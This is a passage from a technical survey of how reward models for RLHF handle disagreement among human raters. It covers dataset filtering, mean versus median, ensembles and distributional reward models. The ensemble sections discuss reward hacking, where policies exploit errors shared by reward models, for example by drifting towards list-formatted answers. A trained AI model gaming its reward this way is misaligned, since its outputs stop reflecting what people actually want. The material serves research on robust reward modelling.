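Suppose the first three annotators give a response 1, 5 and 5. These ratings differ by four points, so two more annotators rate the response and give it a 1 and a 5. Of the ten ways to choose three of the five ratings, only 5, 5, 5 has no disagreement, so the selection step keeps that larger cluster and discards the two 1s. The three 5s easily pass the final check, and the response enters the dataset as a unanimous 5.

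When all ratings are 1s and 5s, this procedure gives the same label as the median of five ratings, so it is just as unstable when opinion is closely split.

With filtering, agreement between annotators on helpfulness (weighted Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Part of the rise came from clearer guidelines, but selection alone also raises agreement. If annotators chose a rating of 1 or 5 by coin toss, at least three of every five ratings would match, so the ratings the team kept would agree perfectly. Removing annotators who consistently disagree with others has a similar problem, because it would also remove annotators who share a minority view.

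*HelpSteer2* acknowledges that ratings can differ because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding, and presents the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. A reward model trained on the dataset scored 92.0% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. But every RewardBench question has one intended winner, so a high score doesn't show that the labels represent divided opinion well.

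### What later datasets do

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues applied the same selection to comparisons, which annotators scored from −3 to 3 with no option for a tie. They averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result. In their example, a pair is scored −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three scores, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so they excluded the pair. They removed 10% of pairs for this reason, and left out of training another 22% whose average rounded to zero.

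What happens to a split can depend on the number of annotators. If three annotators answer −1, −1 and 1, their average rounds to zero and the pair drops out. If two more annotators answer 1, the three closest scores are all 1, and the pair becomes a unanimous preference for the second response.

HelpSteer3-Preference, with more than 40,000 pairs, kept the same rule. Wang and colleagues excluded pairs with wide disagreement because the task was probably too subjective or annotators had missed something important. An expert could correct the label if annotators missed something, but disagreement on a subjective task is accurate information about people's views.

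According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each comparison in MultiPref has votes from two experts and two crowdworkers, and the official label is the majority vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead turns the individual votes in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 into soft labels, counting a tie as half a vote for each side.

Developers can also screen raters for carelessness without checking whether they agree with others, which avoids penalising unusual opinions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Such screening still leaves plenty of noise. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same response only 68% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) likewise finds that the typical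 annotator in PRISM and PluriHarms routinely gives inconsistent ratings, so removing a few bad raters would not eliminate the problem.

### Combining several reward models

The choice between mean and median also arises when developers train several reward models (an ensemble) and combine their scores. A response that exploits an error in one model may not get an inflated score from the others.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of combining five reward models. In one test, an ensemble chose the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 assistant replies. The researchers used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen response beat an ordinary one from the same language model. The table shows the results for reward models that they had pretrained separately.

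| Rule | Summaries, largest models | Summaries, smallest models | Replies, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 72.1% | 81.6% |
| Median | 88.9% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 73.1% | 79.7% |
| Lowest score | 88.3% | 72.7% | 79.2% |
| Average single model | 85.3% | 68.5% | 77.9% |

Every rule beat a single model, and the differences between the rules were small. Variety among the models mattered more than the choice of rule. When the five largest models shared their pretraining and differed only in later training, the mean's success rate on summaries fell from 90.0% to 87.3%. The ranking of the rules also changed with the method. In reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty on drift, the final reward for summaries was 2.43 with the median, 2.37 with the mean and 1.73 with a single model.

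The median needs extra care with Bradley-Terry models, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a prompt does not change its predictions but can change which response has the higher median. Suppose three models score responses A and B at 1 and 0, 10 and 11, and 21 and 20. Two of the three prefer A, but the medians are 10 for A and 11 for B. Subtracting 20 from both of the second model's scores changes the medians to 1 and 0, so A wins. The mean favours A either way. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the training loss that kept each pair's scores centred near zero.

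Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, later showed that several of these rules are special cases of one formula:

$$e^{-R/\beta} = \frac{e^{-r_1/\beta} + e^{-r_2/\beta} + \cdots + e^{-r_K/\beta}}{K}$$

Here $R$ is the combined score, $r_1$ to $r_K$ are the scores from the $K$ models, and a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. $R$ approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

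They illustrate it with ten reward models, eight of which score a response highly while two flag it as suspect. If the eight give it a 5 and the two give it a 1, the mean is 4.2, and the formula gives 2.5 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.4 at $\beta = 0.25$. Subtracting a multiple of the variance gives −1.5 at $\beta = 0.25$, below any model's score, because the scores are far from normally distributed. The median is 5. It is statistically robust, but it is the least cautious choice here because the two low scores don't affect it. If two models had wrongly given the response a very high score instead, the median would have been the safer choice.

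No rule can correct an error that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning pushed an assistant to write about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data, and the whole ensemble rewarded this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains the limit for averages. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones would, and adding more models can never reduce it further than two independent ones would.

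Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the models' scores. If every model overrates long answers by one point, their scores are the same as if long answers were truly one point better. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching result for training. As more models with the same bias are added to an ensemble, the language model's behaviour converges to what the biased average rewards.

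### Why models disagree

Reward models disagree for different reasons than people do. The models in an ensemble like Eisenstein and colleagues' learn from the same human judgements and differ only in the random choices made during training. They disagree mainly where those judgements don't determine a score, such as on text unlike anything the annotators saw, which people might all agree is nonsense.

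Models in an ensemble can also make the same prediction when people disagree. If 60% of people prefer response A and there is plenty of training data, every model may predict 60%. Adding annotators gives a better estimate of what people think, whereas adding models gives a better estimate of what this kind of training produces on average.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared model uncertainty with human disagreement on two image datasets with several human labels per image. Correlations for a single model ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, and measuring disagreement between models instead improved them only modestly. Although the study used images rather than chatbot responses, its result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that small score gaps were a poor indicator of divided opinion.

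Some researchers use models in place of human raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* includes PersonalLLM among its datasets, in which ten reward models score each response and the soft label is the share of models that prefer it. A 60% label means that six of the ten models scored one response higher, which is weak evidence of how many people would.

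## Can a reward model keep the whole distribution instead?

Developers could put off choosing between the mean and the median if the reward model predicted what share of people would give each rating. A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores instead of one number. If 40% of people would rate a response 1 and 60% would rate it 5, it would ideally predict those shares. Researchers have tried several designs, and not all of them can represent a distribution with two peaks.

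| Design | Training data | What the model returns | Can two peaks survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Ratings or comparisons | A bell curve | No |
| Rating categories | Ratings or comparisons | A probability for each rating | Yes |
| Quantiles | Ratings | Scores at fixed points in the ranking | Yes, as a jump |
| Diffusion | Ratings or comparisons | A sample of scores | Yes |
| Several reward models | Vote shares | A weighted set of scores | Only as opposing rankings |

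### What each design can represent

The simplest design predicts a mean and a variance and assumes that ratings follow a normal distribution. The ratings 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 have a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.96. A normal curve with those values puts 55% of its probability between 1.5 and 4.5, where none of the ratings lie, and another 32% beyond the ends of the scale. The curve doesn't show the two clusters, although its large variance still indicates disagreement.

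Zhang and colleagues trained a model of this kind on the individual judgements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each pair of responses, it predicts a bell curve for the gap between their scores. They counted a gap below 0.5 in either direction as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They trained the model to match the share of annotators who gave each answer. If the average gap is zero and its standard deviation is 0.25, the model predicts that 95% of annotators will see a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will, while 23% will significantly prefer each response. In both cases, a Bradley-Terry model would give each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

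Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the probability of each rating from 1 to 5, which can represent any split. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) need only comparisons between responses in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*. They prompt a language model to score a response and record the probability it assigns to each digit from 1 to 9. Training then raises the chance that a score drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other. The predicted distribution can have two peaks, but comparisons provide little training signal for them, because many different pairs of distributions would produce the same 60–40 vote.

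Predicting each response's ratings separately also ignores which ratings come from the same person. Suppose half of annotators rate response A 5 and response B 4, while the other half rate them 2 and 1. Everyone prefers A, but if we draw a rating independently from each distribution, A's is higher only 75% of the time.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts quantiles, such as the rating that 10% of people fall below. Quantile regression uses a version of absolute error that weights high and low guesses differently. For the 10% quantile, the penalty for guessing a point too high is nine times the penalty for guessing a point too low, which pushes the prediction down. For the 50% quantile the penalties are equal, so the model learns the median. In a population with 40% 1s and 60% 5s, the quantiles at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% are 1, 1, 5, 5 and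 5, and the two clusters appear as the jump from 1 to 5 between the 30% and 50% quantiles.

Wang and colleagues point out that predicted quantiles can cross, with the 30% quantile ending up above the 50% one, and that the most extreme quantiles are unstable. Their diffusion reward model works like an image generator. During training, they add random noise to each rating and teach a small network to predict the noise, using a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. To score a new response, they start from pure noise and remove it in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form any number of clusters.

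They argue that earlier designs could not represent a distribution with several peaks. That is true of designs that predict a normal curve, but those that predict rating categories or quantiles can represent one. Each of their training examples has only one rating per quality, such as helpfulness, so the model has to learn about disagreement from similar responses that received different ratings.

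### Several reward models matched to the votes

Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with a set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the combined weight of the models that score A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. By contrast, the members of each ensemble in the previous section all learned the same target and disagreed only because of randomness in training.

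Halpern and colleagues build the set by training one model on the vote shares, training the next on the remaining error, and recalculating the weights after each addition. They prove that a small set can be approximately calibrated no matter how varied the population is. In tests on four datasets, just two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one winner.

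A model that always picks a winner is an easy standard to beat, because it treats a 60–40 vote as 100–0, which gives a squared error of 0.16. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model that predicts 60% for the pair has no error. The set's contribution is that each member ranks all the responses from one consistent point of view.

Those points of view need not belong to real groups. If half of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Pairwise vote shares therefore can't distinguish a population where everyone ranks B second from one where everyone ranks A second.

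### Why comparisons reveal little about spread

With a mean and a variance for each response, the probability that someone prefers A to B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right).$$

Here $r$ is a response's mean, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, 76% of people prefer A. If the means differ by 3 and both standard deviations are 3, the figure is still 76%.

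*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number does not change the predicted votes. Using one multiplier for every prompt would only change the units. But annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ between prompts, and the comparisons alone would not show which prompts divide people more.

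The paper's remedy is to add two yes/no labels for each response, recording whether its quality passes a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which $\Phi$ equals the shares of people who think it passes each bar. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

Suppose the bars are at 2 and 4, and 84% of people think a response passes the first and 50% think it passes the second. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the standard deviation is about 2 and the mean is about 4.

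The formula fails when ratings are split. Suppose 38% of people rate a response 1, 4% rate it 3 and 58% rate it 5. The mean rating is 3.4, but the formula gives a mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 19, because only an extremely wide bell curve could have so few people between the bars. If nobody rated it 3, the formula would divide by zero.

In the paper's experiments, the extra labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, not from panels of people. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with labels from an AI judge chose the intended answer in 80.4% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 73.2% for the same design without the labels and 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the vote shares. On a benchmark of human preferences, however, the model with the extra labels scored 58.2% and the Bradley-Terry model 59.3%. The gain on RewardBench may have little to do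 with modelling the variance, because the labels also pass on another AI system's judgement.

### Do the predictions match human disagreement?

Reward models that output a single score, including two large public ones, achieved only 0.40 to 0.49 at identifying pairs with strong preferences on both sides, where guessing would achieve 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' distributional models did better.

| Reward model | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
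|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 0.46 | 66.3% | 0.48 | 68.3% |
| Mean and variance, older loss | 0.55 | 53.3% | 0.57 | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 0.62 | 66.4% | 0.58 | 68.4% |
| Rating categories | – | – | 0.65 | 65.9% |

The new loss matched the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry model, while the older loss, which ignored ties and strength of preference, lowered accuracy sharply. To detect disputes with rating categories, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5. A 40–60 split between the extremes gives 0.24, and a population with 10% at each end gives 0.01. This was their best detector, but it still ranked an agreed pair above a disputed one about 35% of the time (a detection score of 0.65).

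Wang and colleagues compared the diffusion model's predicted scores with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness it was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same mix of ratings for every response. For correctness it was 0.85, compared with 1.02, but the baseline did slightly better on two other measures, which ignore how far apart the ratings are.

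Even a perfect model could not reach a distance of zero, because each response has only three to five ratings. For the single-peaked population used earlier, in which 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% choose the five ratings in order, a perfect model's average distance from a panel of three would still be 0.70. For a 60–40 split between the two extremes, it would be 0.92. Much of the remaining 0.80 could therefore be noise in the human ratings.

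Wang and colleagues also counted how often the diffusion model's scores fell into several separate clusters. For helpfulness, this happened for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those with a wider range and 63.2% of polarised ones. The rate rises with disagreement, as it should, but the model often produces several clusters where people mostly agree. If these rates hold across HelpSteer2, about 47% of the outputs with several clusters are for responses whose ratings differ by at most one point. Only about 34% are for polarised responses, which make up 24% of the dataset.

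Some of these extra peaks may be real splits that a small panel missed. Others may come from the model's uncertainty. If it cannot distinguish a good technical answer from a bad one, it may predict both a high and a low peak for an answer, even though raters would agree on the score.

### Estimating a distribution from a few raters

A simple way to estimate a population's ratings from a small panel is regularised averaging, which mixes the panel's shares with a typical distribution. If a panel's ratings are 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, and the mix is 80% panel and 20% the single-peaked population above, the estimated shares for ratings 1 to 5 are 34%, 4%, 8%, 4% and 50%. The estimate keeps both peaks but allows for opinions that the panel missed.

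Kagrecha and colleagues tested whether a trained model could do better. They had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and used the answers of up to 18 people to predict the distribution of answers among 19 others. They also grouped the 11 points into five and into two.

| Scale | People needed to match regularised averaging with 18 |
|---|---|
| Two points | About 17 |
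| Five points | About 10 |

On the five-point scale, the trained model needed about 44% fewer people. On the 11-point scale, it needed about 54% fewer.

Kagrecha and colleagues attribute the difference to information that regularised averaging ignores. To estimate how many people would give a 2 or lower, it uses only whether each panel member did. A trained model can also use how low each rating was and who gave it. A 2 from someone who usually gives 1s is a better sign for a response than a 2 from someone who usually gives 4s. A yes/no vote lacks this detail, so a trained model has almost no extra information to use.

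The saving is smaller once the ratings used for training are counted. With losses closer to those used in RLHF, the model needed 29% fewer people on the five-point scale. Kagrecha and colleagues consider a project with 10,000 items and 20 ratings for each, or 200,000 ratings in all. The trained model would need 14 ratings per item plus another 20 for each of 1,000 training items, which makes 160,000 ratings, or 20% fewer. The experiment also had the same people answer every question, whereas annotators in most preference datasets each see only a small part of the data. The method might therefore save less with panels of three to five annotators whose members change between items.

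### Why the choice comes back

Training and selection usually need one number, so even the diffusion reward model averages its scores by default. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy was 56.5% with one sampled score and 65.6% with the average of 32, since an average varies less than a single draw. Chen and colleagues also use the mean of their predicted ratings. When they used the most likely rating instead, performance fell by between 8.7% and 17.5%, mainly because of ties.

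Comparing two distributions directly still leaves a choice, because different methods can favour different responses. One method is to draw a score from each distribution and count how often A's is higher. If A's ratings are 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 and everyone gives B a 4, A wins 60% of the draws, although B has the higher mean. In Wang and colleagues' study of AI judges, this method was about as accurate as comparing means (87.8% against 88.0% with GPT-4o as the judge).

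The same study found that a judge's distribution of scores can narrow before anyone reduces it to a single number. When Llama-3.1-8B generated reasoning before giving a score, the average standard deviation of its scores fell from 0.10 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the accuracy of the mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7%.

A developer can also lower the score of a response whose ratings vary widely. For the diffusion model, Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean. The ratings 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 both have a mean of 3.4, but this rule gives them 2.6 and 3.2. When the model chose the best of several responses, the rule improved on the mean in all nine settings, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points.

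Subtracting the standard deviation also penalises a response when a few people rate it unusually highly. If everyone rates a response 3, its adjusted score is 3. If 10% of them raise their rating to 5, the mean rises to 3.2 but the adjusted score falls to 2.96, although nobody lowered their rating. The study of AI judges used a rule that subtracts only the spread below the mean, which would give 3.01 here. This rule raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama.

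*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* likewise found that ranking responses by a low quantile selected better ones than ranking by the mean, as judged by another reward model. Such gains do not settle how to treat human disagreement, because a penalty on spread makes sense when the spread reflects the model's uncertainty about quality. If people's tastes really differ, the penalty favours responses that divide them less, which is a milder form of the rules that protect the worst-off group.

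### Decisions that do not need one number

Predicted distributions have helped more when the model could skip uncertain cases. Wang and colleagues had the diffusion model skip the 30% of pairs where its sampled scores were least clear about which response was better. Accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, and by an average of 2.8 points on questions with checkable answers. An ordinary reward model could also skip pairs with small score gaps, so only part of this gain may come from predicting the spread.

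Developers can also remove disputed prompts before testing or training. Zhang and colleagues used their rating-category model to find the most divisive 5% of prompts in WildBench, which uses an AI judge to compare chatbots. They read these 50 prompts and found that 42% involved disagreement over whether to comply with or refuse a request, and 16% were underspecified. In the first group, the judge always preferred the answer that complied. Removing such prompts would stop the benchmark from penalising chatbots for a refusal policy that many people support.

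On six of the underspecified WildBench prompts, a chatbot asked what the user meant, and it lost on five of them. In a separate test, an AI judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to requests for clarification. Developers who want a chatbot to ask questions when a prompt is ambiguous may therefore have to change how they score it.

With several reward models, developers can train a separate language model on each and decide later how to use them. They can show several answers or pick a model at random. Halpern and colleagues also suggest combining the answers into one or choosing the model that best fits the user's stated preferences. For highly contested topics, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

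A distribution of ratings does not contain the information needed to match the answer to the user. Knowing that 40% of people would rate a response 1 is not enough to tell whether a particular user is one of them. Suppose 60% of users want answer A and 40% want B. If the system picks between them at random in those proportions, only 52% of users get the answer they want, compared with 60% if it always gives A. Random choice sometimes gives the smaller group its preferred answer, but the system could give all users the answer they prefer by asking them first.
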